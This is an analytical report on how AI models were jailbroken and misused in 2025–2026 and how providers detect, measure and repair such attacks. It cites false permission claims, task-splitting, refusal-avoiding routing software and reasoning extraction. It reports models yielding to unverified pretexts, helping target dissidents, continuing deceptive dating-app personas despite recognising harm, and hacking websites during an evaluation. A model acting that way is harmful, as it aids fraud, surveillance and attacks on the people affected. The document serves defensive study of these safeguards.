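Later reports focus less on conversations of this kind. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign, probably run by a state, that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic had found every class of attacker it investigated using the same approach, including lone individuals. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), in its November edition, describes attackers moving beyond basic prompting to groups of AI agents that work autonomously. In these systems, a person may write the false context once, in an instruction file, and programs then send most of the prompts.

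The companies' reports also support Talos's finding that some attackers switch models when they are refused. Anthropic says that the Chinese AI developer Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable 5's cyber skills by collecting its answers, but gave up because of the safeguards. Zhipu's employees then moved to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. In another case, a researcher working on bird flu used only two of Anthropic's weaker models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones would have blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that this sharply reduced how much Claude could help. A refusal can therefore be useful if it moves someone to a worse model, but this benefit disappears if the other model is just as good.

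### A blocked grant application

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help writing a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The researchers appeared from the application to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute.

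The classifier blocked every exchange about the application. Anthropic's staff investigated anyway because the combination of subject and institution worried them. They found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised its location and sent users' requests through a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't keep prompts and outputs after processing a request. But the platform's developers had also used Claude outside that service for their own work, where they referred to academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's blocks.

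Anthropic banned the accounts within a few weeks of the blocked request, in the same month. Anthropic does not say when the platform started, and the platform may have run for much longer.

The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the developer was using ordinary Claude subscriptions under new identities and had changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals, a common and legitimate complaint about AI models. Claude also helped edit the virus research, which now described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function.

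Claude refused to help with the grant application but later helped with the research papers and the software for avoiding its refusals. The false context was much less dramatic than claiming to be in a hacking contest. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers intended harm, and such research can lead to better vaccines.

### A mailing list and a change of mind

One of Talos's cases includes the argument that changed the model's answer. An email marketer wanted to know which of tens of millions of old addresses still worked. The marketer planned to send each address a real message, such as a notice about an account on a site called Tubely, and record which messages arrived.

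The marketer asked the AI whether this was legal. The AI distinguished between cleaning up a company's own mailing list and writing to strangers, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent" because many recipients had no such account. When the marketer disagreed about the law, the AI conceded the general legal point but maintained that the messages were deceptive.

The marketer then claimed that the addresses belonged to about 50 million former Tubely users. The AI dropped its objection, saying that "the ethical question evaporates". Some of the address lists had the names of unrelated companies, which the AI had just been discussing as a problem. It now suggested that the names were only internal labels, an explanation the marketer hadn't offered.

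Biasini found complaints from 2009 to 2011 that Tubely had collected people's address books and sent invitations to their contacts. Internet records linked the site to the same operator. A model without web access couldn't have checked this, but the list names in the conversation already contradicted the claim.

The AI then did most of the programming, across five recorded sessions. Talos found the case because attackers had left their logs exposed. The published account doesn't give dates for the sessions, so it is unknown how long the marketer operated before anyone noticed.

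Anthropic gives clearer dates for a network of about 70 fake news sites whose operator used Claude to write and rewrite articles. The operator registered the sites within ten weeks in mid-2025. On 11 September, several of them published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. This was one sign that the sites were coordinated, and it was visible on the open web without access to prompt logs. Since the report covers operations that Anthropic ended in December 2025 or later, the account probably stayed open for nearly three months after those articles appeared.

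Outsiders sometimes provide the first clue. Anthropic found the Central African operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian influence, and a Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, OpenAI focuses on patterns of behaviour instead of single exchanges.

### When the request was never forbidden

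A harmful conversation isn't always a jailbreak. Someone may get help with fraud because the safeguards failed, or because the developer never set them up to refuse that kind of request. Anthropic's usage rules prohibit many things that its models can't detect from a prompt.

For example, a Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of characters presented as real people. In two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users, who had to pay to keep chatting. Anthropic found that Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges it sampled. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed that the company was deceiving its customers. In a few exchanges, though, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning and still continued, including when a user disclosed a serious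 illness. Those few look more like safeguard failures.

The Kenyan operation was even harder to tell from legitimate work. One person asked Claude for batches of 50 political posts that looked like spontaneous comments from the public, and used the same template to advertise shops.

The cases can be sorted by how the model responded and whether the user got past a refusal or a filter:

| Case | How the model responded | Did the user defeat a safeguard? |
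|---|---|---|
| A police academy student in China seeking a report on controlling dissent | Refused at first, then named ten citizens to target after further prompting | Yes |
| The Iranian malware developer | Refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but helped with smaller parts | Yes, if the parts count together |
| The dating apps | Stayed in character in nearly every sampled exchange | Mostly no |
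| A researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme | Helped, largely without interference from the biology classifier | No, because Anthropic designed the classifier for other threats |
| A bug-bounty researcher in Talos's logs | Cooperated with work that seemed to have permission | No |

The split-up malware project is the hardest to classify. Each programming job may have been acceptable on its own, so a grader looking at one request at a time would find no jailbreak. But the attacker used the jobs to get something Claude had refused to build when asked directly. It makes sense to call the whole series a jailbreak, since a jailbreak can consist of several inputs.

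The toxin case was different because the classifier worked as Anthropic intended. The company built it mainly to keep beginners from making known biological weapons, while the researcher was studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic might still want to restrict such research.

### The jailbreak collections of 2023 and 2024

By contrast, many jailbreaks in public collections from the early years of ChatGPT were elaborate stories, such as "Do Anything Now". Nearly all the prompts that Piet and colleagues took from JailbreakChat and similar sites were general-purpose wrappers that users could put around their own question.

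JailbreakChat's voting favoured prompts that were reusable and interesting enough to share. A plain claim of permission, such as "this is my own server", would have won few votes even if it worked every time. Such claims may therefore have been common in 2023 though rare in collections of jailbreaks.

WildChat comes closer to ordinary use. Its contributors got free access to a chatbot in return for letting the researchers publish their conversations. Anyone planning a serious crime had good reason to go elsewhere, so WildChat is better for learning what ordinary users try than for studying professional criminals.

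The logs from 2026 come mostly from people working on a project, such as stealing passwords or running a propaganda network. They suggest that these people often don't need a famous jailbreak, and the famous ones may no longer work on the best-protected models. In the test of Fable 5 mentioned earlier, 30 publicly known techniques all failed. The newer logs also include memory files, standing instructions and thousands of tool actions, which a list of shared prompts doesn't contain. A detector trained on the old collections would look for long role-play stories and could easily miss a programmer who says a client has approved the work.

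The older collections and the newer logs come from different people with different aims, so much of the contrast between them may have existed all along. The contrast therefore doesn't establish that attackers' methods became simpler between 2023 and 2026.

### Do simple pretexts really dominate?

Talos's logs probably make simple methods look more common than they are, because a person who leaves logs exposed online is likely to be careless in other ways. Suppose 1,000 attackers get forbidden help from a model, 600 with a plain claim and 400 with a more elaborate method. If 5% of the first group expose their logs but only 1% of the second do, researchers will find about 30 logs with plain claims and four with elaborate methods. Nearly 90% of the recovered logs would contain a plain claim, although only 60% of the attackers used one.

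Even a perfect sample of successful attacks wouldn't show which method works best. If 900 people try a plain claim and it works for 20% of them, 180 will succeed. If another 100 try an elaborate method that works for 80%, 80 will succeed. Most successes would come from the plain claim even though the elaborate method is four times as effective.

The companies' reports have a different bias, since they describe only operations that somebody detected. Anthropic says that openly malicious intent is often a sign of an unsophisticated attacker, while more skilled ones make each exchange look beneficial. The users who get caught may therefore be mostly those who reveal too much. Some Iranian propagandists, for example, hid their location with foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude which institutions they worked for. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on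 investigations of break-ins as well as on Gemini, which may help Google find attackers whose prompts looked harmless.

On the other hand, Anthropic's preference for novel cases should favour unusual methods. The amount of rewording and task-splitting in those cases is therefore fairly good evidence that simple methods are common among attackers who get caught, though it isn't much evidence about those who don't.

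Anthropic's logs also show a far more systematic attack, in which an AI developer tried to extract Claude's private reasoning. Anthropic tries to protect this reasoning because competitors can use it to train their own models. The developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the developer used the ones that worked in a much larger campaign. Someone who saw only that later campaign might have thought the techniques were simple or lucky guesses.

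Whether a jailbreak succeeds also depends on the strength of the model's safeguards. Apart from one case of a competitor copying Claude's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger protections. Red-teamers have usually needed many hours or large automated searches to break safeguards of that kind. The logs therefore support only the claim that simple pretexts often work on models with lighter protection, at least for attackers who later get caught or expose their own records.

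Some claims of permission are true rather than pretexts. One user in Talos's logs was apparently a legitimate researcher whose instructions listed the systems that a real bug-bounty programme allowed people to test. The model cooperated and helped produce more than 40 findings. A criminal could write the same kind of instructions, and the model could not distinguish the two from the text alone.

Sometimes even a complete log doesn't show whether the user had permission. In the 64 sessions that included the password guessing, the user kept test spreadsheets and had a report attributed to a security company, which suggests a paid professional. But the user also tried passwords on a server after acknowledging that it didn't belong to the target. Biasini found evidence for both interpretations. Researchers with months of hindsight couldn't decide whether the user had permission, so it is unreasonable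 to expect a model to judge this correctly from one sentence.

Refusing everyone who claims to have permission would block many honest security workers. Axios quotes Biasini as saying that the models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* warns of an AI "safety penalty" that is becoming an obstacle for security teams.

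Some of the false claims were easier to catch because the conversation already contained text that contradicted the user, or at least gave good reason to ask for proof. The marketer's lists had other companies' names on them, and the password tester had admitted that the server belonged to someone else.

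## What can logs not reveal about why a jailbreak worked?

A complete log of the newsletter conversation contains everything the customer typed before the garden shop's assistant gave away the discount code. The shop's staff can't tell from the log alone which of those words caused the assistant to reveal it. They also can't tell how many other customers got the code without being noticed, what this customer did on other services, or what the customer wanted the code for.

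### Which words made the difference?

Most people who read the log would blame the half-written newsletter, and they may well be right. But the customer also claimed to work at the shop, and the assistant might have refused without that claim. The log contains only one version of the conversation, so staff can't compare it with one that lacks the claim.

They can create the missing versions by replaying the conversation with one element removed at a time. Suppose they replay each version 100 times. Suppose also that the newsletter file began with a note saying the manager had approved it. The invented results below count how often the model wrote the code in any form, and how often the code then got past the shop's filter, which blocks "FERN15":

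| What staff removed | Drafts containing the code | Times the code reached the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 | 60 |
| The blunt request in turn 1 | 64 | 61 |
| The claim to work at the shop | 59 | 57 |
| The manager's approval note | 61 | 59 |
| The blank in the newsletter | 4 | 4 |
| The request to write numbers as words | 63 | 0 |
| Both the claim and the approval note | 11 | 10 |

Without the blank, the model almost never wrote the code. Without the request to write numbers as words, it wrote the code as often as before, but as "FERN15", and the filter blocked every draft. So the customer needed the blank to get past the model's refusal and the spelled-out numbers to get past the filter. The small differences after the other single removals aren't evidence of an effect, since chance alone can easily produce a gap of five or ten between two sets of 100 replays.

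The last row shows that the attack needed some sign of permission, and that either the claim or the note was enough. Staff who stopped after the single removals would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. If the shop now told its assistant to distrust anyone who claims to work there, the attack would succeed about as often as before.

Elements that work only together cause the opposite error. Removing the blank eliminated 56 of the customer's 60 successes, and removing the number request eliminated all 60. These losses add up to 116, more than the total number of successes, so the successes can't be divided into shares caused by each element.

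Testing every combination of elements would avoid both errors, but five elements make 32 versions, and 20 make more than a million. It's more practical to test single elements and then pairs that seem to serve the same purpose, such as two signs of permission, since 20 elements have only 190 pairs.

Deleting a message also shortens the conversation and may leave a later message referring to something that is no longer there. Staff can partly avoid these problems by replacing the message with a harmless one of similar length. They also have to decide what to do with the assistant's reply to the deleted message. Keeping the reply tests whether the customer's words still mattered once the assistant had given it. Letting the model write new replies tests what would have happened if the customer had never sent the message, and the two tests can give different results.

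### What happens inside the model

Replaying a logged prompt can show how its wording affects the answer, but not what the model computes in between. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers before it produces the next token. Prompt logs leave these numbers out, partly because there are so many. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the numbers for a 1,000-token conversation would take up about 260 megabytes, while its text takes up a few kilobytes.

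Anyone with the full text and the exact model can recalculate the numbers. The garden shop can't, because it uses a provider's model over the internet, and the provider can't either if it has deleted that version.

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) looked for signs of jailbreaks in these numbers, using eight fairly small open models. Three were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or refuse. Three were instruction-trained versions, and one was a version of Llama with its refusals removed. The last was Mamba, which has a different internal design.

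For each layer, they arranged the numbers from many prompts in a three-dimensional block, with one dimension for the prompt, one for the position in the text and one for the numbers at that position. They then approximated the block as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

x(i, t, k) ≈ Σ aᵣ(i) · bᵣ(t) · cᵣ(k), summed over r = 1 to 20

Here x(i, t, k) is the k-th number at position t of prompt i, and aᵣ(i) is the strength of pattern r in prompt i. This reduces each prompt to 20 strengths per layer. The researchers trained a simple classifier on those strengths, using prompts already labelled as jailbreaks or harmless.

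The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. It describes these scores as consistently high for all eight models, and the two kinds of prompt were already easy to tell apart in early layers.

This method detects jailbreaks but doesn't explain them. Kadali and Papalexakis warn that a layer where the prompts are easy to tell apart isn't necessarily one that causes the jailbreak. The base models support this warning, because the same separation appeared in them even though they had never learned to refuse and a jailbreak had no refusal to overcome. The classifier is probably detecting a kind of text, such as a role-play story with orders never to refuse, whether or not that text changes what the model does.

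The researchers came closer to testing causes when they changed the model while it was running. They skipped any layer that the classifier rated more than 70% likely to contain signs of a jailbreak. In a test on 100 jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless ones, this prevented harmful answers to 78 of the jailbreaks and left 94 of the harmless answers intact. Skipping just the attention components, which combine information from different parts of the text, prevented harmful answers to only 61 jailbreaks and left 92 harmless answers intact.

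Those figures measure a defence, and they are weak evidence about why jailbreaks work. The researchers counted broken or incoherent text as a success against a jailbreak, but a model with missing layers may produce such text for many reasons. Skipping the same number of layers at random would help to show whether the chosen ones were special. The test also used the Llama version without refusals, so that the model's own refusals wouldn't obscure the method's effect. This suits a test of a defence, but such a model will often answer a harmful request without any jailbreak, so the test can't show how a jailbreak gets past a refusal.

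Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked told the model to play a character and repeated this instruction throughout the prompt. Removing one source of influence left others in place, as with the shop's two signs of permission.

### How many jailbreaks went unnoticed?

A company knows how many jailbreaks its monitoring has found, but not how many it has missed. It can estimate that number by planting known jailbreaks in the traffic. If the monitoring flags 150 of 200 planted jailbreaks, it catches about 75%. If it also found 60 real ones, there were probably about 80, of which it missed about 20.

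Anthropic's plan to run its monitoring classifiers on bug-bounty traffic would similarly produce results that apply to real attackers only if those attackers behave like the bounty's participants. Participants have permission to attack, so they have little reason to hide from the monitoring, and many send hundreds of attempts about the same few questions. Someone who writes "this is my own server" once, in the middle of a programming job, is much harder to notice. The detection rate on bounty traffic is therefore probably higher than the rate on ordinary traffic.

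The planted jailbreaks may also be too easy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. A test set without the institute's attacks would make the monitoring look better than it is.

Tests of this kind can show how many true alarms a company loses when it reduces false ones. Anthropic monitors its own employees' use of Claude, mainly to catch misbehaviour by the model. According to Zvi, a second stage of that monitoring cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms.

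Comparing two detectors gives an estimate without planting anything. Suppose that one detector finds 80 real jailbreaks and another finds 50, and that 40 of them are the same. The first detector caught 40 of the 50 that the second found, or 80%. If it catches 80% of all jailbreaks, its own 80 come from a total of about 100:

estimated total = 80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100

Together the detectors found 90 different jailbreaks, so about ten went undetected. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

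The calculation assumes that a jailbreak missed by one detector is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. But detectors trained on similar examples tend to miss the same jailbreaks. Suppose another 60 jailbreaks each consisted of a believable claim of permission that neither detector could recognise. None would appear in the 80, the 50 or the 40, so the estimate would still be 100 when the true total was 160.

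Less extreme blind spots have the same effect. If the same jailbreaks are easy for both detectors to catch, their catches overlap more than those of independent detectors would, and dividing by this larger overlap makes the estimate too low.

The estimate can also be too high if the detectors specialise in different attacks. A detector for role-play stories and one for strings of nonsense would catch few of the same attacks, and an overlap of 20 would give an estimate of 200. Staff also have to remove false alarms before calculating the estimate, because the two detectors will often raise different ones, which inflates it. The comparison works best with detectors that use different evidence but don't specialise in different attacks, such as a classifier that reads the text and a count of refusals per account.

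Reading conversations at random would avoid the detectors' blind spots, but it is impractical when jailbreaks are very rare. If 10 million conversations contain ten remaining jailbreaks, staff would have to read about 2.6 million conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At two minutes each, that would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work.

### Why banned accounts are a poor measure

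In its Transparency Hub, a page of statistics on how it enforces its rules, Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, but this figure does not necessarily measure jailbreaking.

Anthropic bans accounts for breaking any of its policies or terms, including the rule about which countries may use Claude, and it doesn't break down the total number of banned accounts by reason. The total could therefore include someone in an unsupported country who only wanted help with homework. It might also include the same attacker 40 times if they had 40 accounts, and it leaves out attackers whom nobody noticed.

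In its July update, Anthropic (2026) reported a total of 11.4 million for January to June 2026, nearly eight times as many, but gave no reason for the increase. Jailbreaking may have become more common, but Claude may also have gained users, or the company may have become better at finding accounts or quicker to ban them.

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3% of those appealed. In the following half-year it received 398,000 and reversed 42,000, or nearly 11%. The company may have banned more people by mistake or reviewed appeals more generously, or people with a good case may have become more likely to appeal. Fewer than 4% of banned accounts appealed in either period, so these percentages are weak evidence of how many of the rest were banned by mistake.

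### Activity outside the log

Estimates of missed jailbreaks cover only conversations the company has stored. They exclude traffic under zero data retention and anything the attacker did with another company's model.

Suppose a provider tightens a filter in May, and the number of jailbreak attempts in its log falls by half in June. Attackers may have given up, or they may have moved to a weaker model, as one attacker in Cisco Talos's logs did. The log would look the same in both cases, although the filter prevented harm only in the first.

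An attacker can also split one project across several services, asking one model for the first part of a program and another for the second. Each company then logs only its own half, which looks harmless. Even within one company, the attacker may have used accounts that nobody has linked. If the failed attempts are in another company's log or under unlinked accounts, an investigator can't compare them with the message that worked.

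People who run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can keep their conversations entirely on their own computers. They may not even need a jailbreak, since the model without refusals that Kadali and Papalexakis tested came from a public website. A provider's log can therefore contain very few jailbreaks while many people get harmful help from AI elsewhere.

In 2025 Anthropic also considered what would happen if someone stole its model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. The thief could run a private copy without the company's classifiers. Anthropic thought the vast majority of attackers would find such a theft very challenging. If one succeeded, Anthropic's security records might contain signs of the break-in, but its prompt logs would not include the thief's prompts to the stolen copy.

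Requests made with stolen access to an account do reach the log, but under the customer's name. Software uses an API key, a kind of password, to send requests for a customer. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its real-time classifiers, so a criminal who stole one of their keys could use the model without that filtering. An investigator who didn't know about the theft would see only unusual requests from a trusted customer. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked keys, particularly in markets that sell those of exempt organisations.

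Anthropic expected that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly known on at most one day in every five to ten. It thought an attacker was unlikely to have a secret one for long, because the attacker would have to find it well before all the bounty hunters and everyone who posts jailbreaks online. That seems plausible, but the company can't easily check, because a jailbreak that nobody has noticed could be missing from both the forums and the monitoring results.

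### Intentions and effects

Two people can send the same prompt for opposite reasons. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the blocked chikungunya grant application among attempts to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, but someone trying to prevent an outbreak might have sent the same text. A scientist can ask for help with a form without revealing their purpose.

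Logs also don't show what people did with the answers. Suppose 30 orders use FERN15 in the week after the leak. Some customers may have got the code by telephone, as the shop intended. If the code normally brings in 25 orders a week, the leak may have added about five, or none. The shop can at least check its orders, but a model provider usually has no comparable record of what happened after a conversation about a virus.

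Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) defines "uplift" as how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have caused without it. The company's investigators look at whether AI made the person faster, let them work on a larger scale, or deepened the effect. Logs don't record what the same person would have done without the model, so investigators have to guess.

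Researchers can test how much a jailbreak helps people by giving one group a jailbroken model and another group ordinary tools, then comparing how well they do on the same task. In 2025 Anthropic reported an internal study of uplift from one particular jailbreak and took the result as more evidence that jailbreaks can make a model much less useful. Such a study measures what a typical participant can do with the model's answers, but it doesn't establish what a particular user did.

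### The 133 million contractor exchanges

Companies pay people to talk to their models and rate the answers, and use the rated answers for training. Anthropic first released models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 it didn't run them on any traffic from its platforms for this work. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

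The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to reviewers. The raw transcripts still existed, but nobody had a reason to search them. Outside firms had vetted the workers, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of those firms couldn't have screened out people trying to build such weapons.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during those 11 months and flag harmful biological content. The results narrowed quickly:

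| Group | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 conversations in the last group and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

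The strength of this evidence depends on how often Sonnet 5 recognises misuse. If it catches 90% of misuse transcripts and its misses are independent, it would miss a lone transcript 10% of the time and all of three 0.1% of the time. If it catches half, those figures rise to 50% and 12.5%. The review is therefore good evidence against widespread misuse, but weaker evidence against a single careful person, who would probably use the same disguise every time, so the misses would not be independent. Sonnet 5 also checked for harmful content in what people typed, so it might have missed a project that someone had split into innocent-looking questions.

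The review is weakest on the red-teaming transcripts. Staff sampled 30 of the 378 and found no real misuse, which shows with 95% confidence only that no more than about 35 of the 378 were real misuse. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's own account, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the outside firms, and a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's transcripts would have been in the group that staff only sampled. Reading all 378 might not have helped much, because red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous things, so a malicious worker's requests could look exactly like a colleague's.

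The argument from short conversations is reasonable if a weapon requires weeks of continuous guidance, as Anthropic assumes. But the 50,000 people averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so someone could have had many short conversations. Zvi also argues that a would-be attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, which a single conversation might solve.

Misuse is still unlikely, mainly because very few people want to build biological weapons. This was true before anyone read the transcripts, and reviewing them lowers the estimated likelihood of serious misuse only somewhat further. Summarizing the result as "no evidence of misuse" would mislead readers who took it to mean that someone had checked every suspicious conversation. An outside evaluation of the same risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes,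 2026), doesn't settle the matter, because it covers a different section and is based only on the company's internal version of the report.

A second incident also involved contractors. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking by the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Zvi thinks it unlikely that the contractors used their access for biological weapons, and worries more that they collected answers to train a copy of the model. A search for dangerous biology wouldn't find that, since almost any answer can be useful for training.

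Anthropic said the 11-month gap made it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. It had missed this one in its first risk report, in February 2026, which didn't cover the contractor platforms. It has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low".

If someone said they had got around Anthropic's classifiers, Zvi would think there was a good chance that they had found a route where the classifiers weren't running, rather than a prompt that the classifiers failed to catch. An investigator who studied only the wording of such a conversation could spend days replaying it with one phrase removed at a time and find that every version worked.

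## How do logged jailbreaks become repairs, and how well do the repairs hold?

The garden shop's staff have found the log in which a customer used a half-written newsletter to get FERN15 out of the assistant. Before repairing the filter, they check that it was running during the conversation, because retraining it wouldn't help if someone had switched it off. They then replay the conversation enough times to confirm that the trick still works.

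The shop can cancel FERN15 and issue a new code in a minute, but the filter still needs work because the next customer who uploads an unfinished newsletter will probably get the new code. If a company's model has explained how to make a weapon, the company can't take back the answer.

### How serious is the jailbreak?

A developer with several open jailbreaks has to decide which to fix first, and how. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic lists four things its staff consider: whether the jailbreak is publicly known, how well it works, what each possible repair would require, and how much that repair would disrupt legitimate users. They judge how well a jailbreak works by how many questions it works on and how much of the model's ability it preserves.

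For cybersecurity, Anthropic published a draft scale in July 2026 that leaves out the cost of repair and measures only the danger. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Staff score the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
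| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Expert-level output with severe consequences if misused | Nothing that existing tools can't do |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Many | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to get from the technique to a running attack | The model does most of the work | The attacker needs a lot of skill with language models |
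| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Already public, or nearly as easy to find | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which staff can raise but never lower. They might raise it because one output is dangerous by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, because no quick fix exists, or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0, the lowest grade, whatever its other scores would have been. For example, a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell today would get CJS-0 because that flaw is already publicly known.

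Capability gain concerns skill at the harmful task, such as hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at prompting. A jailbreak might produce work that would help an expert hacker but need an expert in prompting to operate it, or it might be trivial to use but help only beginners.

A grade can go out of date quickly. If someone posts a secret technique on a forum, its discoverability score goes from the minimum to the maximum. If a competitor releases a better model, the jailbreak's capability gain may fall. Weak jailbreaks can also become strong ones. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how red-teamers from the two governments' AI institutes built an automated system for improving attacks, which turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. Jailbreaks with low grades can therefore be fixed later,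 but they should still be fixed.

### Has anyone used it before?

Searching a log for a known attack is much easier than searching for an unknown one. The shop's staff can first search old replies for "fern fifteen", which will find other customers who used exactly the same trick. They can then look for conversations in which a customer uploaded an unfinished document and asked the assistant to complete it. This would also catch people who extracted the wholesale prices, but it would bring in many customers with genuine newsletters. When the new filter is ready, staff can run it over the old conversations.

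If these searches find nine earlier leaks from six accounts, the oldest from eleven weeks ago, the jailbreak is more serious than it looked. Six customers are unlikely to have invented the same trick independently, so someone has probably shared it. The staff could also use the accounts' failed attempts as real examples for training the filter.

A search of this kind can reveal problems that nobody noticed at the time. Zvi describes an Anthropic evaluation in which the model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times. In three incidents, it hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI. These incidents weren't jailbreaks, but the records of them existed before anyone knew to look.

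Ordinary users' logs seem to have contributed little to Anthropic's repairs against biological and chemical misuse. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* says the company had given offline monitoring a lower priority because the results weren't "actionable enough". The jailbreaks Anthropic knew about had come from its bug bounty and from outside red-teamers, so the logs that led to repairs in this area came mostly from people it had invited to attack its models.

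Base rates probably explain much of this. Attempts to build biological weapons are very rare in ordinary traffic, while bounty traffic consists almost entirely of attacks. Attempted cyberattacks are more common, and Anthropic still listed offline monitoring among its cybersecurity safeguards in July 2026.

### Turning one example into a thousand

A single logged jailbreak is too little data to train a filter on. A filter trained only on the shop's newsletter conversation might learn to block the word "newsletter".

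Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, suggested that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind after seeing only a few examples. They were pessimistic about building a filter that resists every attack, since attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release.

Their method relies on what they call jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model reads one successful jailbreak, summarises its strategy, and writes similar prompts for other harmful requests. The researchers made 1,000 attempts for each strategy. They then trained a filter on the results, the original jailbreak, and a set of harmless prompts.

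The researchers tested the idea with six kinds of attack, including requests written in code, requests hidden in a document for the model to complete, and conversations that drift towards a forbidden topic. They gave each defence a few successful examples of each kind, then tested it on new prompts of the same kind and on altered versions, such as requests in a different code. They averaged the results over three language models, each behind a filter on incoming prompts.

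They compared five defences:

- retraining the filter on the generated examples
- having a language model write text-matching rules that block the attacks
- training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts
- showing the filter the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt
- adding protective text to the user's prompt

Retraining the filter worked best. After training on one example of each kind of attack, the filter cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new prompts of the same kind and more than 15 on the altered versions. The text-matching rules also did well on attacks of the same kind but lost much more of their effect on the altered ones, as the shop's filter would suggest, since it matched "FERN15" but missed "fern fifteen".

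Most of the improvement came from the generated examples. When the researchers trained the filter on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, about 12% of attacks succeeded across both types of test. With 1,000 generated attempts for each strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the examples helped less. The success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, and some models in between didn't fit the trend.

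Peng and colleagues also checked that the retrained filter wasn't just blocking more of everything. They adjusted its threshold to keep the original refusal rate, and refusals of ordinary chatbot conversations rose only slightly. However, they had trained the filter on harmless prompts from the collection used in this check, and the original filter was probably not trained on that collection. Part of the apparent improvement may come from this overlap, and refusals could rise more on other kinds of traffic.

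The method also assumes that someone recognises the first successful jailbreak, since it needs an example to copy. In the experiment, a language model classified answers as harmful or harmless, and the researchers treated its classifications as correct. A company searching millions of conversations has no such reliable signal.

### A test on later attacks

Anthropic tried the same approach on attacks by people. It split about 16,000 prompts from the Constitutional Classifiers red-teaming into an earlier and a later half, then generated variations on the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

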